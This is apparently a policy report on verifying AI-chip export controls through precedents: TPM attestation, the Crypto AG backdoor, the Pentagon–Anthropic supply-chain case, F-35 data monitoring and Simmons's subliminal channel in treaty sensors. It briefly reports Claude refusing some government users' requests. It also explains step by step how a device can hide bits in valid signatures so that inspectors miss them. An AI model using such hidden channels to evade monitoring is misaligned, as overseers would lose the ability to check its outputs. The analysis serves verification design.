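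A TPM supports remote attestation by keeping a record of how the computer started. Each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece before handing over control, and sends the result to the TPM. Software cannot write whatever value it likes into the TPM's registers. It can only add a measurement to what is already there:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program that loads during start-up can't erase its trace afterwards. To check the machine, a server on the department's network sends a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the values with those that staff recorded from a computer they trust.

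The manufacturer is mainly involved at delivery. According to the NSA, the TPM stores keys associated with certificates from vendors and manufacturers, and the buyer uses these keys during acceptance testing to confirm the computer's integrity. One certificate lists the parts the computer had when it left the factory, so staff can notice if one was swapped in transit. After acceptance testing, the department can run its own checks for years without contacting the manufacturer.

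Many devices must be bought with a TPM, but not all of the TPM's functions have to be used. NSA's *CSI TPM Use Cases* says that the 2014 instruction anticipated four uses: identifying devices, authenticating them, encrypting data and measuring integrity. The NSA now recommends further uses and says that some may become requirements as the technology matures.

The department therefore accepts attestation in principle. It decides when to send a challenge, keeps the answers on its own network and chooses what to do when a machine fails. The same instruction calls for staff to monitor and correlate the security posture of single devices and groups of systems, which involves far more telemetry than a location check would. A foreign verifier would ask for less data, but the department would no longer decide when to send a challenge or how to respond to a failure.

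On many Intel machines the TPM is a program inside the Management Engine, so a buyer who chose that version would get evidence from a component the buyer could not inspect. To use a TPM with the engine switched off, the buyer would need a separate TPM chip.

### Running a cloud without a line to the supplier

American intelligence agencies have used isolated commercial clouds for over a decade. Amazon opened a region for top-secret work in 2014, and Microsoft and Google later built their own. In May 2024, Microsoft disclosed that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for these agencies. These systems still need updates, licences and hardware checks, but their operators can handle all of these without giving the supplier a live connection.

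To update an air-gapped system, an operator downloads the files on a connected machine, checks the supplier's digital signature, scans the files and moves them inside on a disk or through a one-way link. Microsoft lets administrators export Windows updates from one server and import them into another that has no internet access. Nvidia publishes instructions for installing its GPU management software in air-gapped clusters from local copies of the drivers and containers. Because the files only travel inwards, the supplier doesn't learn when the site installed them or on how many machines, but the site still has to trust code it mostly cannot read.

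Licensing can also be handled on site. Windows computers on a closed network can activate through a server on the premises and must renew with it at least every 180 days. An administrator activates the server itself by telephone. Nvidia has a similar licence server for the software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. An administrator downloads a licence file from Nvidia's website and carries it to the local server, which then lends licences to the virtual machines. A virtual machine that can't get a licence runs at reduced performance.

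This resembles the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues proposed for controlling chips, but it restricts only one software product, and a GPU works normally without that product. Nvidia designed the server for air-gapped customers in general, so its existence doesn't prove that any intelligence agency relies on it. Whether a defence ministry would accept an expiring licence depends on how long the licence lasts and what stops working when it expires.

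An isolated site can use Nvidia's Trust Outpost to attest its AI chips, but Nvidia still decides which firmware measurements count as correct. Staff who run TPM checks can instead record their own reference measurements from an approved machine.

The people who maintain a cloud system can matter more to its security than its network connections. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped Microsoft maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers and entered the commands for them. This satisfied the contract, but the escorts often lacked the expertise to recognise a malicious command, which left the department with little protection. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers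 for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that China would have no further involvement in the department's cloud services.

### Bans on Chinese equipment

The United States has excluded Chinese equipment largely because the Chinese government could give orders to the manufacturers. In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". It did not publish proof of a backdoor in a particular product.

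Congress wrote that concern into purchasing law in August 2018, through section 889 of the annual defence act. Since August 2019 the section has barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment from Huawei or ZTE or, for security uses, cameras and radios from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. A second part, in effect since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of a system.

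Section 889 exempts equipment from distrusted suppliers if it can neither route or redirect users' traffic nor see into the data it handles. A defence ministry could apply a similar rule to verification devices. It might accept a sealed counter with no network connection, for instance, but refuse the same counter if the ministry's data passed through it.

Restrictions on chips came later, in section 5949 of the defence act that the president signed in December 2022. From 23 December 2027, it will limit federal purchases of electronics containing chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It doesn't require agencies to remove equipment they already have. Its sponsors, Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn, cited the security of federal supply chains and the companies' ties to the Chinese state. The five-year delay suggests that Congress was as concerned about long-term dependence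 as about immediate danger.

A 2012 Department of Defense instruction requires chips designed, manufactured or tailored for a specific military use to come from a supplier accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a department agency. This goes further than excluding particular countries, but it doesn't cover an ordinary commercial GPU, even if a military laboratory buys it.

These measures look much like China's limits on Micron and the H20. Both governments have treated a rival state's power over a supplier as enough reason to refuse that supplier's equipment, and both have allowed for the cost of replacing installed equipment.

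### Crypto AG, a backdoor that governments paid for

American officials have good reason to worry about compromised suppliers, because their own government secretly owned one. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company through a Liechtenstein foundation that concealed their ownership. They had the encryption designed so that American and German codebreakers could read messages customers believed were secure. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the operation in February 2020, drawing on the CIA's internal history.

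Customers sent their encrypted messages by ordinary radio and cable, and the intelligence agencies intercepted them and could read them because the encryption had been weakened. The machines did not have to contact their maker, so a buyer who watched for suspicious connections would have found none. The agencies did not need a kill switch or a location function either.

Some people inside Crypto AG noticed the weakness in its machines. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic. Frutiger had visited Damascus to deal with complaints about the machines and had apparently fixed the weakness without permission. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he did not know who owned the firm.

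The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines. They went without a respected Western product, but their caution protected them, while countries that trusted the company's neutrality gave away their secrets for decades. The case undercuts any argument that a ministry can dismiss the fear of a backdoor in supplied equipment as paranoia, or rely on a supplier's nationality and sincere-sounding employees, though it is not evidence that Nvidia has done anything similar.

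### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department treated a supplier's influence over its own product as a national security risk, even though the supplier was American and nobody had shown that it was spying. The dispute concerned software, but the government's argument would also apply to some chip mechanisms.

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude AI models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply chain risk, and he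 made the designation formal on 3 March. Until then, only companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, had received that label, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's security case in a four-page memo. He warned that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. Government lawyers made a related argument at a hearing in May, which Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) summarises as a fear that the company might "pull the plug" because of its ideological views.

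The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
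| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the department, by two votes to one |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into models running on national security systems. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and upgrading it means replacing it with a newly trained one, which the department and outside cloud providers test first. The usage restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

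By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the backdoor argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the government in the press. Judge Rita Lin held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for that criticism. The department had also acted inconsistently. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the usage restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with the company and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

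In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit focused on limits that Anthropic builds into its models before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions in Claude, and these had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

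The evidence for that uncertainty is weaker than the appeals court's summary suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined one of the refusals, which happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve it. Before the designation, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation.

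The appeals judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the government need only consider what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

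CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that concern. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The dissent is more convincing about the law's purpose, since most of the acts the law lists are hostile. The majority's view is easier to understand from a commander's position, because a system that refuses an order causes the same problem whatever its maker intended.

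The two rulings also contradict each other less on the technology than their outcomes suggest. A supplier may have no way to reach a model after delivery but have already decided what the model will refuse to do. Similarly, a supplier may have no way to reach a chip with an offline licence but have already set the limits on its use. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, letting the licence run out could count as denying the use of a system, even if the supplier disclosed the function and had a good reason for it.

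The term "deny" would be harder to apply to a location check that only reports. But the law also covers extracting data and manipulating a system "so as to surveil", so it would probably still cover a foreign-controlled check inside an American military network. An allied government asked to accept such a check could cite the ruling to support an objection, although an American court's reading of a purchasing law would not bind anyone in the negotiation.

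The designation is weaker evidence of how much risk the US government will tolerate. In the weeks after it, officials discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for cybersecurity, and the NSA had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by the California court. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide its services without restrictions. The government would be unlikely to seek those services if it were convinced that the product was sabotaged.

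Nobody in the litigation disputes that the department may choose its own suppliers. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The parties disagree about whether officials may also keep Anthropic out of other contractors' work for the department.

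On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Until it does, the September decision stands. A reversal could restore the requirement of hostile intent, but the department could still reject any product whose supplier insists on limiting how the military uses it.

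## Monitoring of American weapons sold to allied armed forces

The US Defense Department objects when a supplier keeps influence over a system after delivery, but it sells weapons to allies on similar terms. Nearly all of the twenty countries in the programme for the F-35, a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin, depend on a logistics network that sends data to the United States. Armed forces that buy certain American missiles agree to let US officials visit their storage sites and count the missiles. Allied militaries have operated under both arrangements for years, although the F-35's customers demanded changes and the Defense Department has often fallen behind on the counts.

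### What the F-35 sends to the United States

The F-35's network is the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which Lockheed makes. Air forces use it to plan and debrief missions, order spare parts, guide mechanics through repairs and look up technical data, according to Defense News (2019). ALIS also tracks readings from the aircraft's health-monitoring systems, along with training and flight logs, according to FlightGlobal. A successor, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), was still replacing ALIS in March 2025.

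Lockheed and the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the programme for the Pentagon, use data from the jets to judge when they need maintenance and supply parts in time. The same data could show an outsider when and where a country's F-35s fly. The Norwegian air force discovered that one of its jets was sending sensitive military data to Lockheed's servers, according to Israel Defense's *Norway*, which cites a Norwegian news report. A consultant at Norway's defence ministry said the F-35 has more features than the older F-16 and produces more data that must be protected.

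Australia's defence ministry reviewed the security of ALIS in 2013, and foreign partners spent the next five years asking for control over their own data. The Pentagon did not classify the problem as a deficiency until December 2016, but then put it in the most serious category. Internal documents obtained by Defense News record that at least two unnamed countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who then ran the programme, said no partner had ever told him this. The threats are hard to confirm without the countries' names, but the Pentagon did order a remedy.

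Norway and Italy had already set up a software laboratory at an air force base in Florida to manage their mission data separately from the US military. Other partners had written temporary patches that controlled what ALIS sent back, according to FlightGlobal. In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed a contract worth about $26 million to build a proper filter, called Sovereign Data Management. The international partners provided all the money, according to the military news site TWZ.

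The filter lets a country review outgoing messages and block them. Anything it does not block still goes to Lockheed. Partners can withhold, for example, pilots' names and the location and availability of their aircraft. By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the filter, and a version planned for 2020 would separate the releasable parts of each message from the rest.

If an air force withholds too much maintenance data, it may have to carry out extra inspections, and Lockheed may not have the right part ready when a jet breaks down. The partners therefore have good reason to be sparing in using the right to withhold data. Winning that right took them about six years from the Australian review, and they paid to limit what their own supplier could see.

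### The alleged kill switch

In March 2025 the Trump administration cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. News outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then raised the possibility that Washington could remotely disable its allies' F-35s. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* traces the claim to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media, though similar claims had circulated before.

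General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, told a newspaper on 5 March that "we have no indication" that the F-35 can be disabled remotely. Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could remotely control or block the aircraft, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. On 18 March the Joint Program Office said, "There is no kill switch." Vansina's answer is the most careful of the three, since it leaves open whether Belgium had searched for a switch. Nobody has produced evidence that one exists.

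TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States could get much the same result as a kill switch, more slowly, by withdrawing support. Lockheed and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney have kept key data rights, which let them limit the maintenance customers do themselves. Many of the jet's electronic components are sealed, and operators have to send them to designated facilities for repair.

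Buyers also depend on the United States for software. Before a sortie, crews use ALIS or ODIN to load a mission data file. The file contains intelligence about enemy air defences and helps the pilot follow the route where radar is least likely to detect the jet. An American unit programs and tests these files for eleven foreign customers, who pay the full cost. US policy forbids these customers to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, and Washington gave a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. A jet without current files can still fly, but an enemy is more likely to find it and shoot it down.

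A kill switch would disable jets at once. Withdrawing support is slower and more visible, and an air force with a stock of parts could keep some jets flying for a while. A thorough enough software audit could in principle rule out a kill switch, but Belgium would still lack its own source of spare parts.

In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and blocked the delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for.

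Israel obtained much better terms. According to TWZ, it is the only operator to have negotiated the right to fly its jets outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software and carry out the deepest level of maintenance itself. It still needs parts from abroad, and the American unit that prepares mission data lists Israel among its customers. Winter also named Israel as a user of the data filter in 2019, which suggests that some data still went to the United States. Even so, Israel's exemption shows that other customers are dependent partly because of American policy, not just the aircraft's design, so another ally could reasonably ask for the same terms.

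### Buyers who reconsidered

Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the Joint Program Office issued its denial after two American allies publicly said they were re-evaluating their need for fighters. Fortune (2025) describes Canada and European countries as reconsidering the F-35. A former senior US defence official told Defense One (2025) that "most countries probably right now are doing a plan B".

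Portugal backed out of replacing its F-16s with F-35s, according to National Security Journal. Portuguese officials cited the unpredictability of American policy towards NATO allies, and were concerned about possible US limits on software, maintenance and parts, which would not require a kill switch. Other governments stood by the aircraft. *The F-35 Advantage*, a Lockheed Martin publication that collects favourable opinions, quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that he saw no signs of the United States backtracking.

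Portugal had no F-35s to give up. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimates that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the aircraft. He also doubts that giving it up would restore much independence, because British forces would still rely on the United States for targeting, satellite communications, surveillance and munitions, which matter more than the jet's mission data files.

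### Golden Sentry and its inventories

US law requires the president to run a programme that checks how foreign buyers use, store and pass on American weapons. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers sales between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies sell directly to foreign customers.

The buyer consents to monitoring when it signs the sales agreement. *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter in the manual of the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), lists the standard promises. The buyer agrees to use the weapons only for their intended purpose, get written American consent before transferring them, protect them about as well as the United States would, and let US representatives observe and review their use. A government that dislikes these terms can buy elsewhere, but if it buys American weapons and then refuses inspections,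 it breaks the agreement.

Most weapons receive only routine monitoring. American military staff posted to the country record what they see at least once a quarter, often during visits they are making for other reasons. Twenty-one types of equipment need enhanced monitoring because they contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. Portable Stinger anti-aircraft missiles are one example. In peacetime, enhanced monitoring works as follows:

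1. American inspectors certify the buyer's storage site before any delivery.
2. The US military service that supplies the weapons sends their serial numbers to a Pentagon database.
3. US officials check every item by serial number within 90 days of its arrival and once a year after that, and inspect the security of the site.
4. The buyer reports items that it has fired, lost or destroyed, and officials update the database.

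Teams from DSCA also visit to check that the buyer and the local American staff are following the rules. DSCA publishes a schedule at the start of the fiscal year, selects the weapons to be checked 90 days before a visit and names its team 60 days before. Two weeks before the visit, local staff confirm that the buyer's unit commanders have authorised access. If the buyer doesn't give the team proper entry credentials, DSCA writes an unfavourable report. DSCA can order a faster, targeted check when it suspects a violation. Rehman's objection to "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act also applies to the scheduled visits, but the long notice probably makes them much easier for an honest buyer to accept.

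The manual treats encryption equipment differently. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand carry out their own checks on it and report under their own rules, while American inspectors check it in countries without a suitable security agreement. The United States therefore lets its closest allies check some of the most secret items it sells. Other sales have stricter terms, such as electronic monitoring or keeping the item in American custody, and the buyer has to pay for these extra controls.

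### Ukraine and the overdue counts

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the normal procedure impossible. The State Department ordered most US embassy staff out of Kyiv on 12 February, and the American military command for Europe suspended enhanced monitoring six days later. Over the following months, the United States and its partners sent Ukraine thousands of items that required this monitoring.

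The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, as of 2 June 2023, counts were overdue for equipment worth $1.005 billion out of $1.699 billion, or 59 per cent. In a sample of 303 items, American staff had counted 15 in Ukraine and 47 at logistics hubs in a neighbouring country, and Ukrainian forces had counted 73. The evaluation attributed the problems to a shortage of staff, restrictions on their movement, poor control of the database and the lack of a war-zone procedure until December 2022. It did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

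By then the Pentagon had changed the procedure in three main ways. From July 2022, American staff at the hubs counted weapons before they crossed the border. From November, American and Ukrainian personnel widely used barcode scanners. Ukraine also agreed to count most of the monitored equipment itself every quarter and night-vision devices twice a year, and to report losses within four days.

These changes worked fairly well. The share of items with overdue counts had already fallen from 87 per cent in February 2023 to 60 per cent in June, and by May 2024 it was 12 per cent, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The overdue items were worth $200 million, about 8 per cent of a total that had grown to $2.61 billion. Most had arrived in 2022, and the auditors thought Ukrainian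 troops had probably fired many of them before anyone recorded their serial numbers.

Much of the improvement came from Ukraine's own reports, which had errors. Ukrainian forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up that were later found in their stores. This kind of mistake should worry a verifier, because nobody looks for a missile recorded as fired. American staff found the errors by comparing Ukraine's later reports with its earlier ones, which suggests wartime confusion more than concealment.

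Monitored items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine were harder to track, and 30 per cent of them had no inventory data in the database. The donors needed the State Department's consent for each transfer, but the department often did not report the transfers to the Pentagon staff who kept the records.

By June 2026 the Pentagon had found no credible evidence that anyone in Ukraine had illicitly diverted or misused American weapons, according to *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. This finding relies partly on Ukraine's own reports and does not count battlefield capture as diversion.

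Compliance with the monitoring rules got worse in Israel. The Pentagon had inventory records for only 44 per cent of the specially monitored items in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News (2025). The auditors cited staff shortages and changed conditions in the country. The 44 per cent refers to items available for inspection, according to Dayton Daily News, so much of the equipment that inspectors could have reached went uncounted.

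Violations also seem to have few consequences. The Intercept (2025), citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Pentagon had flagged more than 150 possible violations worldwide since 2019, while the State Department had reported three to Congress. Many of the flagged incidents may have been innocent, but a buyer that expects late inspections and mild consequences gives up little by agreeing to be inspected. It would give up much more by accepting a chip rule that automatically punished each missed check.

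### How far the terms carry over to AI chips

Counting by serial number should work for AI chips in a single facility. A defence ministry with 5,000 chips, eight to a server, would have 625 servers. At two minutes a server, an inspector with a barcode scanner could check them all in about 21 hours without connecting the scanner to the ministry's network. The inspector would still need to open a sample of servers, because a label on the case doesn't prove that the original chips are inside. Ukraine's experience suggests that the ministry's own staff could do most of the counting if outsiders compared successive reports and visited occasionally. This would fit the audits that the Chip Security Act allows.

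The count would show where the chips were but not how they were being used. This matters less for a Stinger missile, which has one purpose and can be fired only once. A GPU can be used to plan supply convoys in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon, and it would look the same to an inspector. Golden Sentry is therefore a useful precedent for export controls, which are mainly concerned with where chips end up, but a poor one for an agreement that limits how states use them.

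Consent is harder to arrange for chips because they usually reach a ministry through companies. Golden Sentry relies on an agreement between two governments, but a ministry that buys servers from a dealer or rents them from a cloud company may never sign anything with the United States. Blue Lantern is the closer model because it covers commercial sales. Each seller could instead include an inspection clause in its contract with the next buyer, but Ukraine's records had gaps even though the donors were governments that needed written American consent. Chips that pass through several private resellers would be even harder to trace. For military sites, a direct agreement between governments would be simpler and would let the host negotiate the terms before ordering.

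The countries receiving these weapons were also poorly placed to refuse monitoring. Most F-35 customers are American allies with no comparable aircraft to buy instead, and Ukraine was fighting for survival with donated weapons. An allied ministry buying AI chips has somewhat more choice because it could accept slower chips or keep its old ones for longer, although Nvidia and AMD are both American. A government that regards the United States as a rival has much stronger reasons to refuse, as China's treatment of the H20 showed.

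The F-35 is also weak evidence that governments would accept a kill switch in chips. Its customers already depend on American parts and mission data, so Washington can largely disable the aircraft by withholding them, and a hidden switch would only make this faster. A ministry's installed GPUs, by contrast, would probably keep running without the supplier. A kill switch or an expiring licence would make the ministry dependent in a way it is not now, so its tolerance of the F-35's terms does not show whether it would accept either one.

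The F-35's data filter is a more encouraging model, particularly for the kind of telemetry that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects. But F-35 partners may block the location of their aircraft, and location is what an export-control verifier wants to know about an AI chip. The two sides would need to agree on a short list of items that the host must disclose, perhaps only each chip's serial number and the country it is in, and let the host decide whether to share anything else.

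## Measuring devices in nuclear weapon facilities

An American inspector can count an ally's missiles with a barcode scanner because a serial number reveals nothing about how a missile works. But to check whether a sealed container holds part of a nuclear warhead, inspectors have to measure what is inside, and the measurements could help them work out the design. Since the 1970s, scientists have tried to build equipment that shows whether the container holds part of a warhead and reveals nothing else. The equipment is meant for places at least as secret as a military data centre.

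Measuring devices in nuclear weapon facilities need both certification, which assures the host that they will not reveal secrets, and authentication, which assures the verifier that their readings are genuine. Each makes the other harder. The verifier may suspect that a device supplied by the host is rigged to give the answer the host wants, while the host may suspect that one supplied by the verifier contains a hidden recorder. Either side could tamper with the device while examining it in private, so the other side would have to examine it again. Once the device has measured something secret, the host will not want it to leave, because its memory may hold the reading.

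### Soviet sensors in American silos

According to *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), by Sandia National Laboratories cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, the United States was considering a plan in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the plan in more detail. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, and observers could not tell a loaded truck from an empty one. An attacker would therefore have to destroy all the silos to be sure of destroying the missiles. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. The Soviets needed a signature that the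 Americans could not forge, and the Americans needed to be sure that no other information left the silo.

ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), which summarises an earlier chapter by Simmons, adds that the Soviets would build the cryptographic module and that the sealed unit would contain self-destruct mechanisms. Experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could send more than one bit.

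Parts of this history are uncertain. ScienceBlogs links the plan to a limit of 100 Minuteman missiles in the SALT II treaty, but the treaty the two countries signed in 1979 set no such limit. A reader of the blog suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the MX, a newer missile. Simmons's 1998 summary gives the year, the missile and the number of silos, but does not mention SALT II. An earlier paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), refers only to "various treaty compliance verification schemes" and traces the term "host" to work on a nuclear test ban. The flaw is much better documented than the negotiations around it, and it does not depend on which missile was in the silo.

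### A secret in the choice of signature

In the kind of scheme Simmons examined, the sensor encrypts its message with a secret key. The host has a different key that can decrypt messages but cannot create them, so the host can read each message before forwarding it. To make forgery difficult, every genuine message includes something the receiver expects. In Simmons's example, each message contains 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros. If the host forged an encrypted message at random, the chance that it would decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros would be one in 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536.

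The sensor's designers can cheat as follows.

1. They choose a cipher with two secret encryption keys, both of which match the single decryption key they give the host.
2. The sensor encrypts its message with the first key to send a hidden 0, or with the second to send a hidden 1.
3. The host decrypts the message, finds exactly what it expected in either case, and forwards it.
4. The receiver decrypts the message too, encrypts it again with each of the two keys, and sees which version arrived.

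A sensor can send secret information through which of two valid forms of a message it uses. Every check the host knows how to run will correctly show that the message contains only the agreed answer. Simmons showed that detecting a second key could be made as hard as breaking the cipher itself.

Ten bits have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible values, enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own number. A sensor that hid one bit in each routine reply could therefore send its silo's number in ten replies. But according to ScienceBlogs, each unit stored a site number that only the Americans could match to a silo. Moscow would also have needed the list matching site numbers to silos, or a sensor that could identify its location from its surroundings.

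Later signature schemes can hide much more. Many of them use a fresh random number for each signature, so the same message has a vast number of valid signatures. In the textbook's example, the device hides a secret in ten bits of the signature, whose positions its accomplice knows in advance. The device tries random numbers until those bits match the secret, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. According to Simmons's 1998 summary, the hidden capacity grew from a couple of bits in the first schemes to a couple of hundred in popular modern ones.

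The remedy is a signature scheme such as RSA, in a form that allows only one valid signature per message, so the device cannot select among several. The National Security Agency reportedly accepted that Simmons's attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. That may be right, but the experts who approved the protocol had not prevented it. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

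A defence ministry could make the same mistake with an AI chip, because remote attestation and usage logging both produce signed messages. Its security officers might read every line of a monthly usage log, find nothing secret, and unknowingly send out a message hidden in its signature. They would need to control the chip's signing process as well as the content it signs.

They would also need to know who else might hold the signing key. Anderson's textbook describes seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban, which engineers would fit in a steel tube and bury under concrete in a drill hole. The sensors would generate their own keys after both sides had sealed the package, so neither government would ever have a copy. Otherwise a government could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it. Nvidia's attestation keys,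 by contrast, depend on a secret that the company puts into the chip at the factory.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted a way to put plutonium and uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes under permanent monitoring while the material's shape and composition were still secret. In 1993 the United States had offered to let the IAEA monitor ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two of plutonium, but it could withdraw the material at any time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make weapons, so the inspectors could not have seen everything even if both governments had been willing.

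In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of verification that the parties considered. The least intrusive would have covered only material with no secret properties left, and the most intrusive would have begun when technicians removed warheads from their missiles. The parties settled for the second level, at which inspectors would accept secret objects without trying to establish that they came from warheads.

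They first looked for a measuring method that could not reveal a secret, and found none. British scientists had a similar experience with their own warheads, including Trident. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, report their conclusion that someone with the raw radiation data might be able to reverse engineer parts of the design. The Trilateral experts therefore decided on an information barrier. The instruments would measure the object fully, a computer would compare the results with agreed limits, and the inspector would see only "pass" or "fail". The computer would check three attributes:

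1. The object contains plutonium.
2. It has no more than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, which distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium from the kind that power reactors usually produce.
3. The plutonium's mass is above a minimum agreed for each facility.

Plutonium isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a gamma-ray detector could check the first two attributes. To estimate the mass, the system would also count neutrons, including those that arrive together because they came from the same splitting atom.

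A pass would reveal very little. All weapons plutonium in both countries met the limit on isotopes, and an object that passed a 2-kilogram test might contain 2 kilograms or 5. But the parties had to fix these limits beforehand. An inspector who could choose a new mass limit for each test could start at 4 kilograms, move to 2 or 6 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests would give any mass under 8 kilograms to within 8 grams. Similarly, a device that confirms only that an AI training run is below a permitted size protects the host if a treaty fixes that size, but not if the verifier can keep changing it.

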